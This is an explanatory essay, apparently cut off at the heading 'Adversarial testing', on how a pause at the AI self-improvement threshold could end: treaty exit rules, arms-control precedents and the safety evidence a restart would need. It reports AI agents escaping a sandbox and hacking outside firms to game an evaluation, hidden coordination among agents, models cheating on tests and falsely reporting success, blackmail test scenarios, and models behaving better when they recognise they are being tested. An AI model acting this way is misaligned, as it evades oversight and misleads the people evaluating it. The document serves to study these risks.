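# Conditions for resuming AI progress after a pause at the self-improvement threshold

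## What a halt at the self-improvement threshold is and why its end must be planned

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Several proposals would stop this process near its start, at the self-improvement threshold, the level at which AI does most AI research with little human input. Developers would then stop any research or training that raises capabilities beyond a set level. Most people who favour such a halt want it to buy time, partly for governments to catch up and partly for research on alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. A halt meant to buy time has to end, but the best-known proposals of 2026 leave almost entirely open how that would happen.

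### How close AI research is to the threshold

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a detailed account of the approach to the threshold from inside a company. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In an experiment published in April, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Results were scored on a scale from what the weak supervisor achieves alone (0%) to what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale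 models. The main things Anthropic's staff still do better than the models are choosing what to work on and deciding which results to trust.

More recent evidence on the speed of AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which an outside evaluator spent 11 weeks examining internal company data. Summarising the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for some 80% of the speed-up. The estimate of the speed-up is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

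Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold at about this level: a doubling of the pace of capability progress through AI-assisted research. On November 10 the company stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic's threshold is lower than the self-improvement threshold, because research can go twice as fast while people still set all its goals. Forecasts for the self-improvement threshold vary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

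### Halting, pacing and banning

A halt in this sense leaves existing systems in use. The simplest version appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in the summer of 2026. The government would require AI companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. But companies could generate and store training data beforehand, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Such unused potential, including chips and research ideas, is called an overhang. It builds up during a halt, and a restart can release it.

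Pacing means slowing capability progress without stopping it. One tool is a compute cap, a limit on the computing power used to train AI or do AI research. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, companies would devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In another, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Regulators can tighten or loosen rules like these by degrees.

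The group treats a full halt as a stopgap until such measures are ready. Under that plan, the halt gives way to pacing, and development stays restricted when training resumes. "Ending the halt" can therefore mean either relaxation, which loosens a restriction by a step, or termination, which removes it altogether.

Unlike a permanent ban, a halt has a planned end. In practice, though, a halt that ends only when some condition is met will last as long as a ban if that condition is never met.

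### From an end date to an end condition

In March 2023, the first widely known proposal for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which should make systems that follow them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers were to set up regulators, an auditing system and liability rules.

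In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would channel political will towards them. Six months was formally a minimum, but the signatories named no test for deciding whether to extend it. The short term did let the institute answer the worry about foreign competitors by pointing out that six months was not long enough for them to catch up.

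The appeal failed to secure a pause, The Guardian (2023) reported that September, so no one found out how one would have ended. Max Tegmark, who organised the appeal, told the paper that he had not expected companies to stop. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute issued a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

Three years later, in a June 2026 report, Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The report added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers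 it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It specified none of these, and Anthropic instead promised to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

Within weeks, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, pointed out the omission in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. "A pause toward what, exactly?" Hahn asked. Hahn wanted to know what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well researchers would need to understand what happens inside the models, which institutions would have to exist, and who would verify that they did. Hahn argued that without answers, a pause is "merely a deferral".

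Hahn's commentary overstates the report by describing Anthropic as calling for a worldwide pause. The company asked for the option of one, and people can reasonably start building the means to pause before they decide when a pause should end. The criticism is still valid, because Anthropic itself had treated the ending as part of what makes a pause credible. Its only guidance on the ending was the pause's purpose, to let society and alignment research "keep up" with the technology, and that phrase is too vague to determine when to restart.

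In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

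A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It initially had 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They also wrote nothing about how a slowdown would end.

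That silence probably helped to gather the names. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted and endorsed the text, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that separating preparation from action let people sign who disagree about whether or when to act. Signatories' comments show how far apart they are on how a pause should end. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, signed while promising to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever" and to resist a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates". Both support building the means to pause, but they would want very different rules for resuming development.

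Other proposals do include an ending, in the form of a condition. The Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In September 2026, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California urged the laboratories to agree on a common pace. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says the laboratories should work together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability.

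Unlike a date, a condition ties the end of a restriction to the reason for it, but it gives no certainty that the restriction will end. A condition can also leave much unsettled. The legislators' wording, for example, compares the speed of safety research with the speed of capability progress, which have no common unit.

### The four parts of an exit

A workable plan for ending a halt needs an exit condition, a judge, a form for the restart and a default.

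The exit condition is what must be true before anyone loosens or ends the halt. It can be a date, a technical finding, a political fact such as public consent, or some mixture. Many technical conditions rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Some conditions can be stated more precisely than others. The AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests that regulators might eventually hold each company to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That number is precise, but it relies on what the group calls subjective assessment. Such assessments depend on measurements of AI capabilities, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure.

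Somebody then has to decide whether the condition holds. That could be the developers, outside auditors, a government agency or an international body, and the choice can change the answer. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed over where a set of models stood. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whoever has to certify that a halt can end would face the same sort of evidence as in that dispute over entering the danger zone, with far more money at stake.

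OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach shows what happens when a developer judges its own systems. The company has pledged to pause development at the highest risk level in its safety policy until it can build better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the breach may have reached that level, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

Anthropic's three questions don't cover how development should restart. Developers could resume everything at once, or regulators could relax the limits step by step and check the results before each further step. The choice matters because of the overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement dissolves after chips have piled up unused for years, the excess computing power could feed a very fast takeoff, the kind of sudden jump in capability that the halt was meant to prevent.

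The default is whether a halt continues or lapses if the deciding body reaches no decision. The 2023 pause, which its own organisers described as expiring, would presumably have lapsed, while the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would continue. If a halt lapses unless renewed, those who want more time must assemble a majority, or a consensus, at every renewal. If it continues until lifted, those who want to restart must assemble that support instead, and a few determined objectors may be able to prolong the halt.

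Governments that disagree about AI could easily deadlock over a restart, and the default would then apply regardless of the exit condition. A treaty may also contain a withdrawal clause, which lets one party leave after giving notice. The halt could then begin to collapse because one government chose to leave, even if the exit condition had not been met and no one had consulted the judge.

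## The forms an exit rule can take

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, compares seven exit rules by which governments could relax or end a treaty that limits AI development. Finke grades each rule against four tests and recommends a combination of the rules.

### The treaty that Finke assumes

Finke imagines a treaty between China and the members of NATO. Some states outside it have a weaker but real ability to develop frontier AI. The treaty caps the compute used for training. Finke takes the cap from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty to stop dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks.

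If the treaty sets a cap, the parties can relax it by raising the cap. Finke expects a series of gradual increases and notes that a high enough cap would amount to ending the treaty. But developers can still improve their models under a fixed cap by using better data and algorithms, so the treaty would slow development without stopping it. Near the self-improvement threshold, AI systems might find such improvements quickly. When the parties decide whether to raise the cap, models could then already be far more capable than any the parties had in mind when they signed.

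Finke also assumes that no party can switch off another's AI. Other researchers have proposed systems in which governments hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding a key. Without such a system, a government that breaks the treaty mainly loses reputation. This limits what any exit rule can achieve, because a government that finds the rule intolerable can ignore it with only modest consequences.

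### Four tests of an exit rule

Finke's tests are accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent.

An accurate exit rule relaxes the treaty when the risks have fallen far enough, and not before. To write one, the parties have to agree on which risks they fear, such as AI systems acting on their own, the failure of military deterrence, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. The rule also has to withstand attempts to defeat it, because companies will try to meet the condition whether or not their systems become safer, and other groups may try to keep the treaty in force after the danger has passed.

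A rule is verifiable if it leaves no doubt about whether its condition holds and relies on evidence that every party trusts. It preserves sovereignty if a government can see a way out of the agreement if it changes its mind. Finke thinks governments will want this because their views of AI are likely to shift faster than their views on most treaty subjects. Precedent means the record of similar rules in earlier agreements.

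Exit rules that track risk more closely tend to be harder to verify. Anyone can check whether a set date has passed, but the date is unrelated to risk. A rule based on society's readiness for advanced AI would track risk closely, but that readiness is hard to establish.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking is a prediction of what the parties would want, given two assumptions about their beliefs. The first is that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that frightened will accept a good deal of intrusion, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they agreed to then-unprecedented international inspections. The second is that they expect AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. The more they expect to gain, the more they need an accurate rule for deciding when it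 is safe to continue. Less worried governments would probably rank their freedom to leave first.

### Seven exit rules

The table gives Finke's grades, with the tests in order of importance.

| Exit rule | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit rule | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
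| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Single global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Condition to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are one author's judgements, and some are open to dispute.

**No exit rule.** Some writers think that nobody should ever build AI above certain levels of capability, and a treaty based on that view could omit any provision for exit. It would then fall under the general law of treaties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A single party can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knows of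 no treaty that expressly forbids withdrawal, so omitting a withdrawal clause is about the strictest approach that treaties take.

Finke rates this option as medium for accuracy. If every party consents to end the treaty, the risk has probably fallen, but the treaty could also outlast the danger. A single holdout could block the ending, or sell its consent for concessions on something else. (The grade for precedent is uncertain, since Finke's table has "medium" and the accompanying discussion has "low".)

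The law of treaties also allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests this might apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. That seems doubtful, because the provision covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and governments that negotiated a treaty with outside states in mind would have foreseen this one.

Under a **fixed term**, the treaty runs to a set date, when the parties meet and vote on an extension. This is simple and familiar, and it can keep the pause in place while experts work on a better condition. However, the date may not match when it is safe to resume. If developers are confident that the parties will not renew, they can also spend the end of the term preparing to scale up, which adds to the overhang. The parties could widen the restrictions to cover such preparation, but a wider treaty is harder to enforce.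 Because the date is known in advance, lobbyists can also time their pressure to the vote.

**Withdrawal for extraordinary events.** Many arms control treaties let a government leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The government has to describe the events, but other governments don't have to agree that they justify leaving. Under such a rule, a government could leave an AI pause for reasons unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Other governments may also reject its explanation. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise it.

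**Absence of AI incidents.** Existing AI systems would stay in use under the treaty, so the parties could monitor the harm these systems cause and relax the cap after a period with few incidents. They would have to choose a tolerable number, because zero is unattainable. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The parties would also have to decide whether each incident is the fault of the AI system or of its user, owner or manufacturer.

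Finke points out that anyone who wanted to prolong the treaty could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted to end it would have a reason to hide incidents. Finke also accepts that a good record with today's systems is weak evidence about stronger ones, so the medium grade for accuracy seems generous. The high grade for verifiability also seems generous, given the disputes over blame.

**Single global project.** Scher and colleagues' draft makes the end of the treaty depend partly on creating one internationally monitored AI project. Finke assumes the cap would still bind everyone else. With no rivals to race against, the project could spend more on safety and slow down when it needed to. People can easily check whether such a project exists, but its existence does not make AI safe. Its managers would still have to decide how fast to go and when to stop. Governments might also hesitate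 to create a body that could become more powerful than any one of them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

**Progress in preparedness.** Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that reduces the risks of AI, from alignment research to society's ability to withstand cyberattacks and economic upheaval. The parties could appoint a council of experts and relax the cap when the council approves.

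An exit rule could depend on the council's forecast of the overall danger, such as the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the treaty. Such a rule would be easy to get wrong. Finke's example, as worded, ends the treaty if the danger is substantially *lower* with the treaty in place, the opposite of what a careful drafter would want. Governments might also disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against extinction, or how much risk to accept, and could come to see the council as a limit on their sovereignty.

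Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a fixed list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke's candidates include mathematical proofs that a system meets safety requirements and full explanations of a model's outputs that people can understand. Developers would work toward passing whatever tests were on the list, so a weak test would be worse than none. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Finke doesn't endorse any particular condition or consider any of them sufficient alone. Preparedness is still the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but that grade seems to apply to a good condition that nobody has written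 yet.

**Condition to be written later.** The parties could accept the cap now and agree to work out the exit condition while the cap is in force. Meanwhile, they would learn how the restrictions affect safety research. Finke does not grade this option on accuracy or verifiability because both depend on what the parties eventually write.

Finke also considers avoiding the problem by restricting dangerous capabilities directly, such as the ability to replicate without human help or to do a large share of today's intellectual work. Finke suggests that such a restriction might never need relaxing because it would target the danger itself. But a capability can be dangerous in one system and safe in another. If researchers learned to build trustworthy systems that could do most intellectual work, a ban on that capability would block those systems too, and the parties would need an exit rule to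 lift it.

### What earlier treaties provide

Finke looked for models in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit provisions deal mainly with governments that want to leave before that purpose is met.

| Treaty | If the parties decide nothing | How one party can leave |
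|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Continues after a minimum of about 14 years | Two years' notice, no reason needed; ends the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Continues indefinitely since 1995 | Three months' notice, extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Continues indefinitely | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Continues indefinitely | Three months' notice, extraordinary events |
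| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Continue indefinitely | One year's notice, after the first four years |
| START (1991) | Lapses after 15 years | Six months' notice, extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Continues indefinitely | One year's notice, after the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Continues indefinitely | Twelve months' notice, extraordinary events |

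The survey probably found no test of success because most of these treaties aim at something permanent. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, do not expect germ warfare ever to become acceptable. The drafters of a halt meant to buy time would expect the halted work to become acceptable eventually, so they would have to write a test of success, which the surveyed treaties lack.

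Finke thinks the closest parallel may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Article XVII in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* set a term of 15 years, unless a later arms reduction agreement replaced it. The two governments had to meet at least a year before the term ended to consider an extension. The treaty would continue for another five years "if the Parties so decide", and could be extended again in the same way. If they disagreed or made no decision, the limits would end.

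The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, provided for its own continuation after an initial term, whereas START left open whether it would continue at all. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN disarmament office's edition of the text, includes the rule in Article X. It called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties could make the treaty permanent or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not end the treaty immediately. In May 1995 the parties made it permanent.

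New START, the 2010 successor to START, shows how limits can lapse without a decision to drop them. It ran for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five, which the United States and Russia used. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never responded to the offer. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries' strategic weapons without any legally binding limit (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that there were no talks.

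### The ozone treaties

The idea of writing the condition later comes from the ozone treaties. In the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985), governments committed to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, "with a view to the adoption of protocols". They did not yet know enough to agree on specific limits. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018), every country has ratified both treaties, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of the century.

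Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast for years of study without restrictions. The cap would come first, and the parties would leave only the condition for lifting it until later. This changes who gains from delay. In 1985, a government that disliked limits on ozone-depleting chemicals gained time whenever the second stage was delayed. Under a cap with no end date, delay would instead hurt the governments that wanted to resume AI development. But if the cap expired unless the parties agreed on a second stage, delay would help those governments.

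The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by making a tighter limit the default. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), required consumption of the main group of chemicals to fall to 80% of its 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The second cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, voted otherwise. They also had to decide in the light of expert assessments, which the protocol required at least every four years. A government that wanted looser limits therefore needed a large coalition and could not get them by stalling.

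The protocol also let the parties adjust the limits without writing a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption could change the reductions for everyone. The parties later dropped the weighting by consumption and required separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties, according to an amendment text from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. Weighting votes by computing power would let the United States, and perhaps China, block any change alone, while equal votes would let countries with few chips outvote them both.

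### Finke's recommendation

Finke recommends a treaty that ends after five years. During that time the parties set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions must cover preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and they need the parties' acceptance. If the parties have not accepted them by the end of the term, they can agree on a two-year extension or let the treaty expire. Any party can withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

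The plan thus combines three of the seven rules, and the central one is the condition to be written later. Finke ranks accuracy above everything else, yet favours the one option whose accuracy is unknown. This choice can reasonably be defended, because nobody can write a good condition today, and a body with five years and a clear task might. If it succeeds, the parties will have a preparedness condition, the type with the highest grade for accuracy, but if it fails, they will have only a fixed term, which Finke grades low. The plan's merit therefore depends heavily on how likely the parties are to agree, which Finke does not estimate.

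The default makes agreement less likely. NATO has 32 members, so with China the treaty would have 33 parties. If one of them wants to resume development immediately in the fifth year, it can reject the proposed conditions as too strict and then refuse an extension. Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither an extension nor termination, but a five-year treaty would presumably lapse, ending the limits even though nobody had shown that AI was safe.

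The prospect of a lapse would affect the talks, because cautious governments might accept weak conditions rather than have no cap. Finke requires the parties to consent to the conditions so that they are not "either too lax or too strict". If the cap lapses by default, this requirement protects much better against strict conditions than against lax ones. Finke offers a variation in which only a chosen group of parties has to agree. Fewer governments could then cause a deadlock, but any workable group would have to include the United States and China, and either could still let the cap expire.

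An extension gives the parties two more years to negotiate but does not change their incentives. It also requires agreement, and Finke does not make clear whether they could extend again. Finke calculates the notice period from data but gives no similar calculation for the five years or the two-year extension. Five years is a long time in a field where, by METR's estimate, one leading company's progress on well-defined tasks recently doubled in speed.

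The parties could instead follow the Montreal Protocol and keep the cap until a large majority votes to raise it. A government that wanted to raise it sooner would have to persuade the others or withdraw. Finke's withdrawal clause would let it leave within four months, but it would have to give notice, claim extraordinary events and take the blame, none of which a lapse would require. The blame matters because Finke's treaty relies mainly on reputation. However, this approach makes it more likely that the halt never ends, and some governments might refuse to sign.

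The four months' notice protects the parties against a state outside the treaty. Finke imagines one that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

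The notice period works less well against a party that wants to break away. Existing AI systems stay in use under the treaty, so a large party would already own data centres full of chips and could start a bigger training run on the day its notice expired. The remaining parties would have four months to respond. More than two-thirds of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites have notice periods at least that long. Helfer notes that Barbara Koremenos, who co-wrote that study, also found that treaties that face enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods. Finke's treaty has a severe enforcement problem, because its parties could gain a great deal by breaking the cap and have little power to punish anyone who does.

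## What evidence could show that restarting is safe

Progress in preparedness, the exit rule that Finke grades highest for accuracy, depends on somebody being able to tell whether a new AI system would be safe. A popular proposal is for the developer to show this with a safety case, an idea from engineering. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers usually build one. The designer draws a boundary around the system, states the conditions in which it will operate, and argues that its risks under those conditions are acceptable. The argument usually covers intended use but not deliberate attacks.

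Long doubts that anyone can apply this method to advanced AI without first solving some hard scientific problems. The method is especially hard to apply to AI-driven research, because the system's main product is other AI systems. These do not exist when the developer writes the safety case, and nobody can predict what they will be able to do or where they will operate.

### What the safety case would have to claim

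A safety case for restarting AI-driven research would need to support the claims that the system does not pursue hidden aims, that the successors it helps to build do not either, and that people would notice a failure early enough to correct it.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked through a case of this kind for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In their scenario, one copy of the agent answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge decides which one earns the reward. The rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy.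 The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the point where neither could do better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction below a set limit.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last of these defines fairly precisely what it means to notice failures in time. If a single decision can do at most ρ damage, and the agent makes k decisions before the developers can retrain it, then an uncorrected fault can do at most ρk damage. That total has to be small compared with everything at stake. The isolated data centre and the regular resets are meant to keep ρk small.

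This arrangement would be harder to rely on in a full restart, because a bad decision about how to train the next model could do far more damage than a bad answer to a narrow research question. The scenario also assumes the agent is not extremely superhuman, which might stop being true after a few generations. Even for the limited scenario, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument.

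Extending the case to successors adds a difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce the evidence that the next one is safe. People and agents together estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the new agent starts work, which includes helping to assess its own successor. The assessment therefore has to cover both whether the new agent is scheming and whether people will be able to check its safety research well enough to judge the agent after it.

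Small chances of error add up over a chain of assessments. If each assessment has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, ten in a row are all right about 90% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is about 60%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that developers must also recheck earlier guarantees, because a system that revises its own method of improvement may loosen its criteria for accepting later changes. Permission to restart would have to cover one generation at a time or rest on evidence about the whole process, which is harder to get.

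The recent record of noticing failures is poor. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At the self-improvement threshold, a delay that long might span several generations of models.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes minimum safeguards for when AI agents automate most of a company's research. Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do the work. They should have tools that detect agents misusing computing power, for example to start unauthorised training runs. They should also not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. That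 last rule would be hard to apply in a restarted programme, where AI would produce most of the evidence and people would have little time to read it.

### Behavioural tests

The most direct way to look for hidden aims is to put a system in many situations and record what it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. The testers then see whether the model blackmails the engineer.

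Such tests do find faults. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks in 29% of samples. Newer models can look much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model.

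However, a low failure rate can mean that a model behaves well or that it recognises tests. Peralice took one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one sentence in one environment. Still, a tester who used only the prompt with the added line would have measured about a fifth of the cheating rate found without it.

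Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

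Other research gives no standard way to correct test results for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that it would voice less of this suspicion. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when given a staged opportunity. But the studies reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) differ on the size and even the direction of the effect, and one found at most small effects in open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

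More realistic tests would be harder for a system to recognize as tests, but they would still be proxies for alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on reducing ten known alignment failures, as measured by public benchmarks and automated audits. The researchers did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a restart would bring. A clean test record could also come from either an aligned or a misaligned system because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, a misaligned system may deliberately behave as its developers expect an aligned one to behave.

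### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* separates four claims that people might then make: that they saw no failure, that the system passed the test suite, that it will not fail in use, and that it cannot fail. Statistics can help with the third claim under two conditions.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all 10,000 are clean is (1 − p) raised to the power of 10,000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003. If the true failure rate were any higher, a perfect record would be less than 5% likely. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. (For any large number of clean trials n, the bound is roughly 3/n.)

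A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows 3,000 failures in 10 million uses, and a company running AI researchers around the clock could reach that many uses quickly. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Test suites often fail to meet one of the two conditions, independence. If the 10,000 trials are ten variations on each of 1,000 scenarios, and the variations always pass or fail together, the testers have only 1,000 trials' worth of evidence, and the bound rises to about 3 in 1,000. The other condition is that the tests resemble real use. If the system acts differently when it recognises a test, the trials measure only its failure rate in tests, and the bound does not apply to real use, however many trials are run.

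Whether 3,000 failures matter depends on how much harm each one could do. Flawed answers may be tolerable if a colleague catches them the next day, but even a single failure in which an agent copies itself to outside computers may not be. No feasible number of random tests would be enough for failures of that kind.

### Adversarial testing

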